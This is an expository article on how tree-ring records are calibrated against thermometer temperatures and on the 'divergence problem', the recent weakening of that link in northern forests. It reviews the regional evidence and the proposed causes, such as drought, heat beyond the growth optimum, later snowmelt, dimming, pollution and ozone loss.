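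With so few values, a high correlation can occur by chance. By the usual 5 percent standard, a correlation across 100 independent pairs of values is statistically significant if it exceeds about 0.20. The threshold rises to 0.67 with nine pairs and 0.95 with four, so the correlation of 0.8 in the four-year case above is not significant.

Annual data can't make up for this, because year-to-year variation dominates the usual scores. Suppose summers warm steadily by 1 °C over a century, while individual summers vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The rings in one forest follow both the yearly variation and the warming, while those in another follow the yearly variation equally well but not the warming. For each forest, a researcher calibrates a direct regression on the first 50 years and tests it on the last 50. The table shows the expected results, ignoring chance variation.

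| Measure | Rings follow the warming | Rings miss the warming |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over the whole century | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| RE in the last 50 years | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| CE in the last 50 years | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Average error in the last 50 years | −0.25 °C | −0.50 °C |

The second forest passes both tests with positive scores, although its rings contain no trace of the warming. Its correlation is almost as high as the first forest's. For a true correlation of 0.7 and a 100-year record, chance alone could put the measured correlation anywhere between about 0.58 and 0.79.

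The average error is more revealing, but even the first forest's estimates are 0.25 °C too cold because regression reduces their variance. The average error also rests on only one comparison, between the first half-century and the second. Moving the weather station or a change in the forest could produce a similar offset.

Briffa and colleagues found this difference between year-to-year and longer-term agreement in the average wood density of their northern network. After they filtered out changes slower than about ten years, the correlation between density and summer temperature was about 0.7 for 1881–1981. For data smoothed over decades, the correlation was 0.89 for 1881–1960 but fell to 0.64 when they extended the period to 1981. A test based on year-to-year changes would have shown little of this weakening.

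Researchers can leave the affected decades out of the calibration, but Briffa and colleagues point out that this further reduces the opportunities to verify slow changes.

A match between slow changes isn't conclusive either, because any two series that rise over a century will be correlated, even if they are unrelated. The Council notes that a strong relation between a proxy and temperature can become weak once researchers remove the trend from both. It advises them to use scientific knowledge of how the proxy responds over short and long periods to decide whether to keep the trend.

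Some checks don't need thermometers. Sheppard mentions comparisons with other natural archives and with historical documents. These can confirm that a period was cold, for example, but natural archives need their own calibration, and written accounts rarely give temperatures in degrees.

### Combining many proxies

To estimate the temperature of a continent or hemisphere, researchers combine records from many places. The simplest common method is composite plus scale, in which they put the proxies on the same scale, average them into a composite, and adjust the composite to match the mean and variance of the thermometer record.

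Averaging proxies reduces noise, just as averaging trees does in a chronology. For example, if 16 proxies each correlate at 0.4 with the same temperature series and their noise is independent, their average correlates with it at 0.87. The three conversion formulas give increasingly similar results as the correlation approaches 1, so a good network also reduces the loss of variance.

The method assumes that the composite's relation to temperature stays the same. If a few trees change their response for unrelated reasons, the average may hardly change. But if trees across the network stop following the warming at the same time, the composite will not show the warming either, however many trees it contains.

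Principal component regression replaces dozens of chronologies with a few combinations, called principal components, that weight the chronologies unequally to preserve as much of their variation as possible. It then regresses temperature on these components. Using fewer predictors makes a chance fit less likely. The method assumes that the components' relation to temperature is stable. When some trees change their response to temperature, the resulting error depends on how much weight those trees have.

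The way researchers prepare data for this method can create a false trend. The National Research Council repeated a test based on work by McIntyre and McKitrick, using 50 artificial series of 600 values each. Within each series, each value depended partly on the one before it, but the series had no signal in common. The Council measured each series from the average of its last 100 values, as a researcher might do with the calibration period. The leading component then shifted noticeably in those 100 values, and it gave the most weight to series that happened to differ between the calibration period and the rest of the record.

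Some methods reconstruct a map of past temperatures by filling in areas without proxies, based on how temperatures in different places were related during the thermometer era. These methods also assume that those relations were the same in earlier centuries. Christiansen and Ljungqvist avoid this assumption because the relations may have been different, in which case the reconstruction could understate past variability.

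Bayesian methods start from a forward model, which describes how climate produces the proxy. *On Bayesian Modelling of the Uncertainties in Palaeoclimate Reconstruction* (2012) explains that researchers estimate the model's parameters from calibration data. They then combine the model with a prior, which describes the temperatures they consider plausible before looking at the rings, to calculate a range of probable temperatures for each year.

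Schofield and colleagues show that the Bayesian approach gives the same result as direct regression if it assumes that temperature affects the rings and that every year's temperature comes from one bell-shaped distribution with a constant average. Direct regression therefore implicitly assumes that past centuries had the same average temperature as the calibration years, though researchers are often trying to find out whether they did.

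In a test on the Torneträsk pines, letting the average temperature change gradually over the centuries moved some temperature estimates for 1600–1650 by more than 4 °C. Yet when each half of the thermometer record was held back in turn, the models predicted it about equally well.

Many of the new estimates were too cold for trees to survive. Giving temperatures below 4 °C a prior probability of only 1 percent hardly changed the result, because the ring data outweighed it. The researchers then added a firm rule that trees don't grow below 4 °C and gain nothing from warmth above 20 °C. This removed the impossible temperatures and reduced the long-term warming trend. For the summer of 1599, the 95 percent range was then 4.1–7.8 °C, which doesn't overlap with the 8.1–12.0 °C range from the model with a constant average.

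Data assimilation combines proxies with climate-model simulations. The researcher starts with a set of simulated climates, uses a forward model to predict what each proxy would have recorded in them, and adjusts the simulated temperatures towards the actual proxy values. More reliable proxies cause larger adjustments. For one proxy and one temperature, the calculation is:

new estimate = starting estimate + K × (temperature implied by the proxy − starting estimate)

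K is the variance of the simulated temperatures divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the proxy's noise in degrees. With the figures from the first example, K is 1/(1 + 1.02²), or 0.49. If the starting estimate is 0 °C and the proxy implies 1.5 °C, the new estimate is 0.74 °C, the same as direct regression gives. More proxies can bring the estimate closer to the truth, and the simulations supply physically based relations between places.

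The result still depends on those simulated relations and on a forward model fitted to the calibration years. If trees have stopped responding to extra warmth and the forward model doesn't allow for this, their unchanged rings will bias the temperature estimate downward. A researcher can let the modeled response level off or vary over time, but needs evidence from outside the rings to decide how.

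The choice of method can greatly change a reconstruction even when the data are the same. Bürger, Fast and Cubasch (2006), in *Climate reconstruction by regression*, tried 32 variants of regression on artificial proxies made by adding noise to a simulated climate history, and the results did not converge on a single history. Anchukaitis and Smerdon (2022), in *Progress and uncertainties in global and hemispheric temperature reconstructions*, report similar differences with real data, including in an experiment where 15 research groups worked from the same tree-ring measurements.

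Anchukaitis and Smerdon also discuss a global reconstruction by PAGES 2k, an international consortium that collects temperature proxies. The consortium applied seven methods to a common set of proxies, including 210 with roughly annual values. The results showed similar changes over periods of several decades but differed widely over centuries. Anchukaitis and Smerdon think the similarities probably reflect the shared proxies, especially in the first millennium, when few records are available. Only 22 of the 210 extend back to the year 500. They conclude that the published uncertainty range, which reflects differences between the methods, leaves out much larger uncertainties caused by changes in the number, location and sensitivity of the proxies.

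## Where and how tree rings departed from thermometers

Jacoby and D'Arrigo first reported the divergence in *Tree ring width and density evidence of climatic and potential forest change* (1995), a study of white spruce in Alaska. They sampled trees at the northern and upper limits of the forest, where summer warmth should control growth, and found that the temperature signal had weakened in recent decades in both ring width and maximum latewood density.

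Over the same decades, tree growth had also begun to vary with local rainfall. Jacoby and D'Arrigo tested this with a Kalman filter, which lets the strength of a relation change over time instead of fitting one value to the whole record. The relation with rainfall first became statistically significant after the 1960s. Rainfall had also declined, so they suspected that warming was leaving the trees short of water.

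### Hundreds of northern sites

Three years later, a much larger study found a similar departure across the far north, suggesting that the problem in Alaska was not just local. *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* (Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues, 1998) compared wood density with summer temperature across North America and Eurasia. It used 314 sites, 83 of them in North America, according to *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains* (Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues, 2026). Each site typically supplied 24 to 30 wood samples from 12 to 15 trees.

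Briffa's group detrended each sample with a Hugershoff curve and averaged the sites into eight large regions. They then put each region's tree-ring and temperature series on the same scale and subtracted one from the other. The difference should stay near zero if trees follow temperature. But density fell while summers warmed, and the smoothed tree-ring series ended up more than one standard deviation below temperature in some regions, and more than two in a few cases.

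### Slow changes and yearly changes

*Trees tell of past climates*, also from 1998, shows that the agreement between tree rings and thermometers weakened on decadal timescales. For the average of more than 300 sites, Briffa and colleagues found that the decadally smoothed correlation fell from 0.89 for 1881–1960 to 0.64 for 1881–1981. The year-to-year correlation for 1881–1981 was about 0.7.

Squaring the last two figures gives the share of slow variation that density and temperature had in common, which fell from 79 to 41 percent. Adding 21 years to an 80-year record cut this share almost in half, so those years must have differed greatly from the earlier ones.

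This is trend divergence. Density still responded to temperature from year to year, but the level around which it varied was falling. On average, wood formed in a warm summer in 1980 was therefore less dense than wood formed in an equally warm summer in 1940.

Even with hundreds of sites, the evidence for the slow change is limited, because smoothing over decades leaves only about 20 independent values in a 101-year record, and only about four of them come from after 1960. However, Briffa and colleagues found the same change in separate averages for different parts of the network, which makes a chance result less likely.

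In Alaska, the year-to-year agreement weakened too. For their 2007 review, D'Arrigo and colleagues averaged five regional tree-ring series from the state and compared the average with June–July temperatures. The correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the early twentieth century but later fell until little agreement remained.

To check whether a difference in trend could explain this, they converted both series to first differences (each year's value minus the previous year's), which almost eliminates slow trends. Warming of 0.3°C per decade, for example, adds only 0.03°C to each yearly change. The correlation between first differences was 0.62 for 1910–1969 and 0.31 for 1970–2002, so the shared variation fell from 38 to 10 percent.

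The records are so short that chance could still have contributed to the difference. If the true correlation had stayed the same, a difference this large would occur about 7 percent of the time. But the correlation with July–August rainfall also changed, from weakly negative early in the century to between 0.3 and 0.4 by its end, as one would expect if water had begun to limit growth.

The symptoms can also occur separately, as they did at two sites at the northern treeline in Canada. D'Arrigo, Jacoby and colleagues (2009), in *Tree growth and inferred temperature variability at the North American Arctic treeline*, studied white spruce along the Coppermine and Thelon rivers, more than 1,000 km apart. The table gives correlations with temperature at the nearest weather station, using readings from 1933 onward for Coppermine and 1950 onward for Thelon.

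| Site and measure | Months compared | Correlation to 1979 | Correlation from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coppermine, density | May–August | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Coppermine, ring width | June–July | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Thelon, density | April–August | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Thelon, ring width | July–August | 0.56 | 0.06 |

At Thelon, ring width declined as the climate warmed and stopped tracking temperature from year to year. With slow changes filtered out, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.05, a drop that would occur by chance less than 3 percent of the time. At Coppermine, ring width continued to rise with temperature, but its year-to-year changes no longer matched those in temperature. This is the reverse of what Briffa's group found, although the year-to-year match at Coppermine had never been close.

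Some of the apparent weakening in the link between Thelon's tree-ring density and temperature comes from the choice of months. The correlation since 1980 was 0.50 for June–August and 0.30 for April–August.

### The map of the decline

In *Annually resolved patterns of summer temperature over the Northern Hemisphere* (2012), Osborn, Briffa and colleagues mapped the density decline with an enlarged network of 387 chronologies. They discarded 46 that had no clear summer temperature signal and averaged the rest within boxes of 5° latitude by 5° longitude.

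Next, they calculated the gap between measured temperatures and those estimated from density, averaged over all the boxes north of 50°N. They summarised this gap as a curve that was flat until 1930 and changed increasingly fast afterwards. Finally, they correlated the smoothed gap in each box with this curve.

The correlations were between 0.5 and 0.9 over much of central and eastern Canada, and across northern Eurasia from central Scandinavia to eastern Siberia. They were near zero in the far west of North America and in north-western and south-eastern Europe. A high correlation means only that a gap developed with the same timing as the average one, but a second map, showing the size of the effect, had a similar pattern. Osborn and colleagues found that the decline had virtually no effect on the year-to-year relation between density and temperature.

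D'Arrigo and colleagues report that the original study also showed a difference by latitude, with the variation shared by density and temperature declining by 5–12 percent in the more southern regions and by over 30 percent in some northern ones. They suggest that cold may have limited growth less at some of the southern sites to begin with.

Briffa's group found the largest gap in Siberia, but this result is disputed. Esper, Frank and colleagues (2010), in *Trends and uncertainties in Siberian indicators of 20th century warming*, reanalysed 78 Siberian sites with a detrending method that preserves more of the slow changes, and found no significant or widespread divergence. They also found that the correlation with temperature did not differ significantly before and after 1940. The two analyses differ on the trend in Siberia, which depends heavily on how researchers process the data, but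 neither shows a general loss of year-to-year agreement there.

The near-zero values in far western North America seem to conflict with the findings from Alaska. One possible reason is that the map covers only density, while much of the Alaskan evidence concerns ring width. The sites also differ, since Briffa's group sampled cool, moist forests that weren't strictly at the treeline, whereas Jacoby and D'Arrigo worked at the forest's edge.

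Tree growth's response to warmth also varied within Alaska. The 2007 review describes a study by Lloyd and Fastie of eight treeline sites, where trees grew less in warmer years after about 1950 in every area except the wettest, the Alaska Range. Growth declines were more common at warmer and drier sites. Barber and colleagues found a similar loss of sensitivity far from the treeline, in 20 productive spruce stands in the interior, where the fastest-growing trees had lost the most sensitivity.

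Only a few cases come from farther south. Hinoki cypresses in central Japan followed early spring temperatures until about 1962, after which the correlation was no longer significant. In Tibet, the climate signal in a set of density records weakened in recent decades. But there are few density records from lower latitudes, and few tree-ring records of any kind from the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. The divergence may look like a northern problem partly because most of the data come from the north.

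### Ring width against density

Neither measure is consistently more reliable. In Briffa's network, ring width and density both departed from temperature after about 1950 or 1960, and the departure was clearer in density. In Alaska and northern Canada, ring width has often done worse:

- In Alaska's Wrangell Mountains, ring width became less sensitive to temperature after about 1970. Density at the same sites did not, and researchers used it to estimate summer temperatures back to 1593.
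- At the Firth River in Alaska, ring width tracked rising temperatures poorly after the 1950s, while density did better, as the Anchorage Daily News (2011) reported.
- On Alaska's Seward Peninsula, both measures weakened. Density began to do so around 1950, and the change became more noticeable after about 1970.

Wilson, D'Arrigo and colleagues (2007) note in *A matter of divergence* that ring-width estimates of average Northern Hemisphere temperature did not fall behind thermometer readings until about the mid-1980s. The divergence in Briffa's density network began more than two decades earlier.

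Briffa and colleagues found that ring width and wood density both fell relative to temperature, which helps to rule out soil fertilisation as the explanation. When foresters fertilise soil, trees can grow faster but form less dense wood. If this had happened across the north, density would have fallen while ring width rose to match or exceed the warming.

Calculating the area of wood added each year corrects for the widening of the trunk. In white spruce from northern North America and larch from north-eastern Siberia, this area increased from about 1850 to 1940 and then levelled off, despite later warming. The density of their wood had no long-term trend until it began to decline around 1950 or 1960.

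More recent measurements from Canada's Yukon Territory also show tree-ring density following yearly temperature changes while departing from the longer trend. Kunz, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring potential drivers of divergence in tree-ring based temperature reconstructions*, sampled white spruce at two sites and compared density with May–August daytime maximum temperatures from 1901 to 2021. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.61 and remained significant in every 31-year window. Yet density fell below the level expected from temperature after the 1970s at one site and after the 1980s at the other. Blue intensity, a cheaper optical substitute for density, showed a larger gap. The gap narrowed in both measures in the last few years of the record.

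### Records that kept following temperature

At Sol Dav in Mongolia, Siberian pines provide a ring-width record about a thousand years long, and their growth rose strongly with recent warming. D'Arrigo and colleagues map 15 records that match local temperatures without divergence. Some come from mountains well to the south, such as those in Colorado and Nepal, but others come from northern Quebec, the northern Yukon, northern Scandinavia and western Siberia. These records show that northern trees can keep following temperature, but not how often they do, because Wilson's group chose only records that didn't diverge.

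In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, similarly described the divergence as apparently restricted to some far northern regions and "certainly not ubiquitous even there" (quoted in *Note de lecture*, 2014).

In several places, D'Arrigo and colleagues found records with and without divergence close together:

| Place | Diverged or lost sensitivity | Did not |
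|---|---|---|
| Taymyr Peninsula, Siberia | Larch ring width, since about 1970 | Another long ring-width chronology |
| Wrangell Mountains, Alaska | Ring width, since about 1970 | Density at the same sites |
| Lake Clark, Alaska | Some spruces at two sites, after 1950 | Other spruces at the same two sites |
| European Alps and nearby | Spruce in three Swiss valleys | High-elevation spruce in the Bavarian Forest and Austrian Alps |
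| Mongolia | A few newer chronologies, to a limited extent | Most of the pines at Sol Dav |

Species alone doesn't account for these differences. Spruce lost sensitivity to temperature in some places and kept it in others, and larch and cypress lost it elsewhere. Species may still matter locally. In the Swiss region, chronologies from other species tended to track temperature more consistently than those from spruce.

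Neighbouring trees also respond differently to warming, which the regional climate cannot explain. At each of eight sites around the Arctic, Wilmking and colleagues found some trees that grew more with recent warming and others that grew less or hardly responded. They suggested that slope, the direction it faces and the depth of frozen ground leave some trees drier than others. Averaging the two groups can produce a chronology with a weak temperature signal even if half the trees still respond normally.

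Any theory of the divergence has to explain these exceptions. A change that affected all northern forests equally, such as the rise in carbon dioxide, should have affected both records in each pair, unless something protected the trees in one of them. Local drought can explain differences between neighbours, but it doesn't easily explain why density declined at about the same time in Canada, Scandinavia and Siberia. D'Arrigo and colleagues concluded that several causes probably contributed, in combinations that varied with place and species.

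Sol Dav shows that strong warming alone doesn't make trees stop responding to temperature, but evidence from the site can't establish which explanation of the divergence is right. The pines there don't seem to lack water, which is consistent with drought causing the divergence elsewhere. But the site is also south of the zone where Briffa's group found the greatest divergence, so its trees may have escaped some other influence that was strongest in the far north.

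### What the early data could not show

The density series in Briffa's *Nature* study ended in 1983, according to Kunz and colleagues, so the study covered little more than two decades of divergence. The average in *Trees tell of past climates* continued into the early 1990s, but with fewer sites at the end. Later fieldwork extended the record in some areas. For instance, most of the Siberian trees that Esper and colleagues used came from a 1991 expedition, and their last complete rings formed in 1990.

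The early data therefore included almost none of the rapid warming since the 1980s. They couldn't show whether the gap would keep growing, level off or close, as it has begun to do at the two Yukon sites. They also couldn't show whether the year-to-year agreement would last. The near-zero correlations for ring width at Coppermine and Thelon occurred after 1980, when Briffa's comparison was almost over.

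Researchers can use newer wood to answer these questions only where thermometer readings also continue. In Siberia east of the Urals and north of 60°N, Esper and colleagues found just 13 weather stations with data for 1910, and six of them had no reported data after 1990.

New samples may also change where divergence is known to occur. Kunz and colleagues collected wood along the Rocky Mountains in 2022 and 2023 and found that wood density north of 60°N still followed summer temperature, while density at southern sites had lost year-to-year agreement with it since the second half of the twentieth century.

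## Physical explanations for the divergence

Researchers have proposed five main physical causes of the divergence: drought, summers too warm for extra heat to increase growth, later snowmelt, weaker sunlight, and ultraviolet damage from ozone loss. These changes overlapped in time, so the timing of the divergence doesn't identify its cause. However, the explanations differ on which forests should be most affected and whether rings should also stop reflecting the difference between warm and cool summers.

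| Proposed cause | Where the effect should be strongest | When it should appear | Expected symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | Warm, dry regions and fast-draining ground | Hot, dry summers | Weaker yearly agreement with temperature; growth starts to follow rain |
| Temperature above the optimum | Places that have warmed past it | The warmest summers | Yearly agreement weakens, then reverses |
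| Later snowmelt | Regions with more winter snow than before | Years after snowy winters | Weaker response to early-summer warmth |
| Reduced sunlight | Cloudy northern forests | From the 1950s, with some recovery after about 1990 | Growth or density drifts down while yearly agreement mostly survives |
| Ozone loss | High latitudes | As ozone declines | A similar downward drift |

### Drought

Warm air draws more water out of soil and needles. A tree short of water closes the pores in its needles, which saves water but also shuts out the carbon dioxide it needs for growth. Heat can therefore slow growth even near the treeline.

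*Reduced growth of Alaskan white spruce in the twentieth century* (Barber, Juday and Finney, 2000) is the best-known test of the drought explanation. Barber's group measured ring width, density and carbon isotopes in 20 stands in interior Alaska, and compared them with an index of temperature and precipitation. Carbon isotopes are useful here because a tree that closes its pores takes up relatively more of the heavier form, carbon-13. According to D'Arrigo and colleagues, the index showed unprecedented warm, dry conditions in the late twentieth century, and Barber's group concluded that drought had reduced growth.

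Esper and Frank object that these trees never had a clear temperature signal. If rings follow temperature only loosely, the two series will sometimes diverge, and a researcher can mistake the latest divergence for a new phenomenon. The study is therefore better evidence that drought limits spruce in the Alaskan interior than that tree growth there once tracked temperature and then stopped doing so. *Vulnerability of white spruce tree growth in interior Alaska*, which combines tree rings with demographic studies and experiments, also finds that warming has led to widespread growth declines in the region.

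Evidence from the Alps also supports the drought explanation. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe an 896-year spruce record built from 208 living and historic samples in three Swiss valleys. The trees' response to rain strengthened between 1858 and 2002, particularly in warm periods, as expected if the main limit on growth shifted from lack of warmth to lack of water.

Ring width can also lose its temperature signal where researchers find no sign of drought. *Varying boreal forest response to Arctic environmental change at the Firth River* (Andreu-Hayles, D’Arrigo and colleagues, 2011) examined white spruce at the treeline in north-eastern Alaska. Year-to-year changes in ring width agreed well with summer temperature from 1901 to 1950 but showed no significant relation to it from 1951 to 2001. Comparisons with precipitation and a drought index showed no coherent pattern. But climate data are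 poor in this area, and the nearest long temperature record came from Dawson, about 540 km away, so the study could have missed a local drought effect.

### Summers above the optimum

Warmth increases a tree's growth only up to a point. As temperature rises, photosynthesis levels off and eventually falls, while respiration, which burns sugar, keeps increasing. A treeline forest could therefore warm past the temperature at which it grows best, even with plenty of water.

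D'Arrigo and co-workers tested this idea in 2004 on white spruce at Twisted Tree–Heartrot Hill, a treeline site in Canada's Yukon Territory. They first fitted a straight line between ring width and temperature for the years before 1965, but it consistently overestimated ring width for 1965–1999. They then fitted an inverted-U curve, in which growth rises with temperature to a peak and then falls. The peak lay at an average of 12.4 °C in July and 10.0 °C in August, and summers had consistently exceeded both values since the 1960s.

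A simple curve of this shape, used here only for illustration, is:

G = G_max − c·(T − T_opt)²

G is the growth index, T is the July temperature, T_opt is the optimum, and c sets how sharply growth falls on either side of it. The slope, −2c·(T − T_opt), gives the effect of a slightly warmer July on growth. The table uses an optimum of 12.4 °C and invented values of 1.10 for G_max and 0.05 for c.

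| July temperature (°C) | Growth index | Change in index per extra °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 11.4 | 1.05 | +0.10 |
| 12.4 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| 13.4 | 1.05 | −0.10 |
| 14.4 | 0.90 | −0.20 |

A tree-ring index of 1.05 could correspond to a July temperature of 11.4 °C or 13.4 °C. A researcher who calibrated on cool decades would infer the lower temperature and miss 2 °C of warming.

The slope also determines how closely the rings follow temperature from summer to summer. Once the average July temperature reaches the optimum for growth, slightly warmer and slightly cooler summers both produce slightly narrower rings, so the correlation with temperature falls to about zero. This matches the ring widths in Alaska and at the Thelon River that stopped following temperature from year to year. It doesn't match the density network of Briffa's group, where wood density was still higher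 in warm summers than in cool ones while its average level fell.

The Yukon result also depends on the weather record from Dawson. The 2004 study used a version from the Global Historical Climatology Network, which had corrected the readings for changes at the station. The researchers preferred it partly because its warming resembled that at other stations in the region. A Canadian version, corrected from the same raw readings, shows less warming. In their 2007 review, D'Arrigo and colleagues therefore advise a more cautious interpretation. If the Canadian version is more accurate, the divergence at the site remains but is considerably weaker, and the two optima need revising.

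Corrections matter because they can change how unusual recent summers appear. If a correction lowers the early temperatures, later summers lie further outside the earlier range, and flat growth looks more like a reaction to heat. Esper and Frank cite the Yukon study as a case for caution, since the far north has few neighbouring stations to check such corrections against. The figures of 12.4 and 10.0 °C are estimates from one site and one version of one station record, and may not apply to white spruce elsewhere.

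Lange, Buras and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Regimes Override Micro-Site Effects on the Summer Temperature Signal*, examined hot, dry years more directly, using 319 Scots pines at 12 sites along a 2,200 km line from Finland to western Siberia. For each site, they compared the 28 driest and 28 wettest years from 1901 to 2013, based on April–July water balance (precipitation minus the estimated evaporation the weather could cause). At most of the Russian sites, ring width and density followed summer temperature less closely in the dry years, which were also warmer. In Finland the difference was small.

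The dry years were spread evenly over the period, so a cause that grew through the century, such as rising carbon dioxide, can't easily explain the contrast. A temperature limit could explain it. In the dry, warm years, July averaged 13.0–14.5 °C at the Finnish sites and 15.5–17.1 °C at the Russian ones. But July rainfall was also 20–48 mm lower than in the wet years, so the comparison can't separate the effects of heat from those of lack of water. Lange's group used a flexible curve to remove slow changes from the ring data, so their results concern year-to-year agreement and can't explain a divergence in trends.

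Drought doesn't easily explain why the link between minimum density and July temperature weakened in northern Swedish pines. Homfeld and colleagues found that the correlation between minimum density and a drought index was below 0.3, and rainfall didn't help explain the change. At a wetter, warmer site in Scotland, minimum density had no link with July temperature to begin with. Homfeld and colleagues suggest that warming has changed how the Swedish trees form their rings. The link between maximum density and temperature weakened slightly after 1980 at both sites, which could be an early sign of divergence or a result of the trees' uneven ages.

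### Later snowmelt

Soil stays cold under snow, so a tree may not start growing even when the air is warm. If more snow falls in winter and melts later, the tree does not grow during the first warm weeks of summer, but the average measured temperature still includes them.

*Influence of snowfall and melt timing on tree growth in subarctic Eurasia* (Vaganov, Hughes and Kirdyanov, 1999) used ring width and density records, together with a model that simulates growth from weather conditions, to explain the divergence in northern Siberia. D'Arrigo and colleagues report that the study linked the trees' weaker response to temperature with an increase in winter precipitation since the 1960s, which would have delayed both snowmelt and the start of growth.

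Even a short delay could matter, because trees at some northern sites add wood for as little as four weeks a year. Losing one of those weeks would remove a quarter of the season.

However, this explanation applies only to regions where snow has increased. More snow should also affect ring width more than maximum density, which depends mainly on late-season temperatures, yet the divergence in Briffa's network was clearer in density. Satellite observations are another difficulty because they suggest that many northern areas have become greener and that the growing season may have lengthened, although this doesn't rule out a later start in parts of Siberia.

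### Weaker sunlight

Industrial pollution puts fine particles, called aerosols, into the air. Aerosols scatter and absorb sunlight, and can also make clouds form more readily and last longer. D'Arrigo and colleagues cite estimates that the sunlight reaching the ground fell by 4–6 percent on average between 1961 and 1990, and by 3.7 percent per decade at many Arctic sites. Researchers call this decline dimming. Some measurements show a recovery since about 1990, as industrial countries reduced pollution.

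Dimming could weaken the link between tree growth and temperature because a forest can receive less light while its summers become warmer. Cloudy northern forests should be the most vulnerable, since they get little light and have a short growing season. In dry regions, a slight loss of sunlight may even help trees by reducing the water they lose. This difference would explain why the divergence is concentrated in the north.

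Stine and Huybers (2014), in *Arctic tree rings as recorders of variations in light availability*, tested these predictions with 263 density records from north of 50°N. They divided the sites into four groups by whether each was cloudier or clearer, and colder or warmer, than the median. They then examined two periods when sunlight decreased.

Stine and Huybers first tested the effect of light using 15 large volcanic eruptions between 1300 and 1950. They compared tree-ring density in the five years before each eruption with density in the eruption year and the year after. Density fell more in cloudy regions. When they averaged the records within boxes of 15° latitude by 15° longitude, the size of the drop had a correlation of 0.44 with light limitation, an index based on typical cloud cover. Eruptions also cool summers, which could itself lower density, but cloudy, relatively warm sites responded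 more than clear, cold ones, which is hard to explain by cooling alone.

For the second test, Stine and Huybers used 1955–1975, when Arctic sunlight fell by an estimated 10 percent, about half the estimated dimming after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. At the tree-ring sites, temperature rose by 0.13 °C per decade while density fell by 0.21 standard deviations per decade. They removed the part of each density record that varied with local temperature and measured the trend in the remainder. The remainder fell strongly in both cloudy groups, less clearly in the clear, warm group, and not at all in the clear, cold group.

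The correlation between this decline and light limitation was 0.65 across the boxes, so cloudiness accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in the decline among them. The correlation had the same sign in all seven tree species with enough data and was statistically significant in four. The decline was not significantly correlated with water limitation (−0.14), so drought is unlikely to be the general cause across the Arctic, even if it matters in Alaska.

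This is the broadest evidence for any of the five causes, but it is indirect. Stine and Huybers used a map of typical cloudiness because they had no measurements of how light changed at each site. Another harmful influence concentrated in cloudy forests could produce the same pattern. Few of the records extend far beyond 1975, so they couldn't tell whether density recovered when sunlight did.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the divergence. Briffa's group subtracted one series from the other, whereas Stine and Huybers used regression. The two methods produce maps that correlate at only 0.27. In trials with artificial data that contained a light effect, regression detected it 80 percent of the time and subtraction 48 percent. Stine and Huybers think this may be why earlier researchers missed the connection.

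### Pollution in Siberia

Pollution can also harm trees without dimming the sky. Kirdyanov, Krusic and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological and conceptual consequences of Arctic pollution*, studied both effects, starting around Norilsk, a nickel- and copper-smelting city in northern Siberia. They collected wood from 46 living and 503 dead larches and spruces at eight sites along a line about 150 km long. At a heavily polluted site where every tree had died, sulphur, copper and nickel in the rings peaked in the 1960s. By the early 1980s, all the larches at the sampled sites up to 69 km east-southeast of the city were dead.

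The Norilsk larches stood near one of the largest pollution sources in the Arctic, and the correlation between their ring width and June–August temperature fell from 0.42 for 1924–1969 to 0.02 for 1970–2015. Severe pollution can break the link between growth and warmth, but direct poisoning near Norilsk doesn't explain why trees in remote parts of Canada diverged. Researchers have suspected sulphur dioxide in a few other places, including the cypress forests of central Japan.

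For the wider effect, Kirdyanov and colleagues averaged ring widths from seven sites away from the Norilsk plume, spread over more than 1,400 km. They compared this average with the output of VS-Lite, a model that simulates ring growth from monthly climate data. For each month, the model calculates:

growth = min(g_T, g_W) × g_E

Here g_T and g_W are the growth rates that temperature and soil moisture would allow, and growth follows the lower of the two, the limiting factor. The last term, g_E, represents sunlight, which in the standard version depends only on latitude and time of year. The researchers also made a version in which sunlight varied from year to year. The table gives the correlations between simulated and measured ring widths after smoothing over ten years.

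| Model version | 1901–1969 | 1970–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Without dimming | 0.48 | −0.38 |
| With dimming | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Without dimming, the simulated trees grew faster after 1970 as summers warmed, while the real ones slowed. Adding dimming removed the mismatch, and the paper concludes that dimming can explain the divergence around the whole Arctic.

The evidence is weaker than the correlation of 0.79 suggests. The researchers inferred sunlight from the difference between day and night temperatures, which usually shrinks under cloud. They smoothed this series over 21 years and estimated how many degrees corresponded to a given change in sunlight as part of the fit. When they instead used radiation from a reanalysis, a model-based reconstruction of past weather, the results were unsatisfactory.

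The fitting procedure also chose the model's settings by how well they matched the rings in both 1901–1942 and 1943–2015. The good match after 1970 is therefore partly a result of fitting, not a successful prediction of years held back for testing. After such heavy smoothing, the 49 years from 1970 to 2018 contain only about five independent values, so another series with a similar slow decline might have fit equally well.

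The two dimming studies also differ somewhat on timing. Stine and Huybers place the greatest loss of Arctic sunlight between 1955 and 1975, while Kirdyanov and colleagues find that pollution and the day–night temperature range began to change together in the early 1970s. Conditions may have differed between regions, but direct measurements are too sparse to show whether they did.

Büntgen, Kirdyanov and colleagues (2021) are more cautious in *Arctic aerosols and the ‘Divergence Problem’ in dendroclimatology*. Their short commentary uses results from the same modelling experiment, calls dimming a "plausible" large-scale explanation, and recommends extending the experiment across the Northern Hemisphere. It also notes that northern North America, Russia and China have few measurements of pollution, cloud and sunlight from the first half of the twentieth century. Without these measurements,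 researchers can't establish how much light the trees received when their growth still followed temperature.

### Ozone loss and ultraviolet light

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, so more reaches the ground when ozone declines. Limited experiments suggest that this radiation can impair photosynthesis in some plants. In 2004, Briffa and two co-workers proposed that the increased radiation had reduced wood density across the north, because such a widespread change seemed to need an equally widespread cause.

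D'Arrigo and colleagues describe a preliminary test by Briffa's group, which correlated ozone with the part of each region's tree-ring density that temperature didn't explain. Satellite measurements had shown ozone falling since 1979 over all land north of 40°N, though with large changes from year to year. The correlations were marginally significant in some northern regions, and Briffa's group considered the result far from conclusive.

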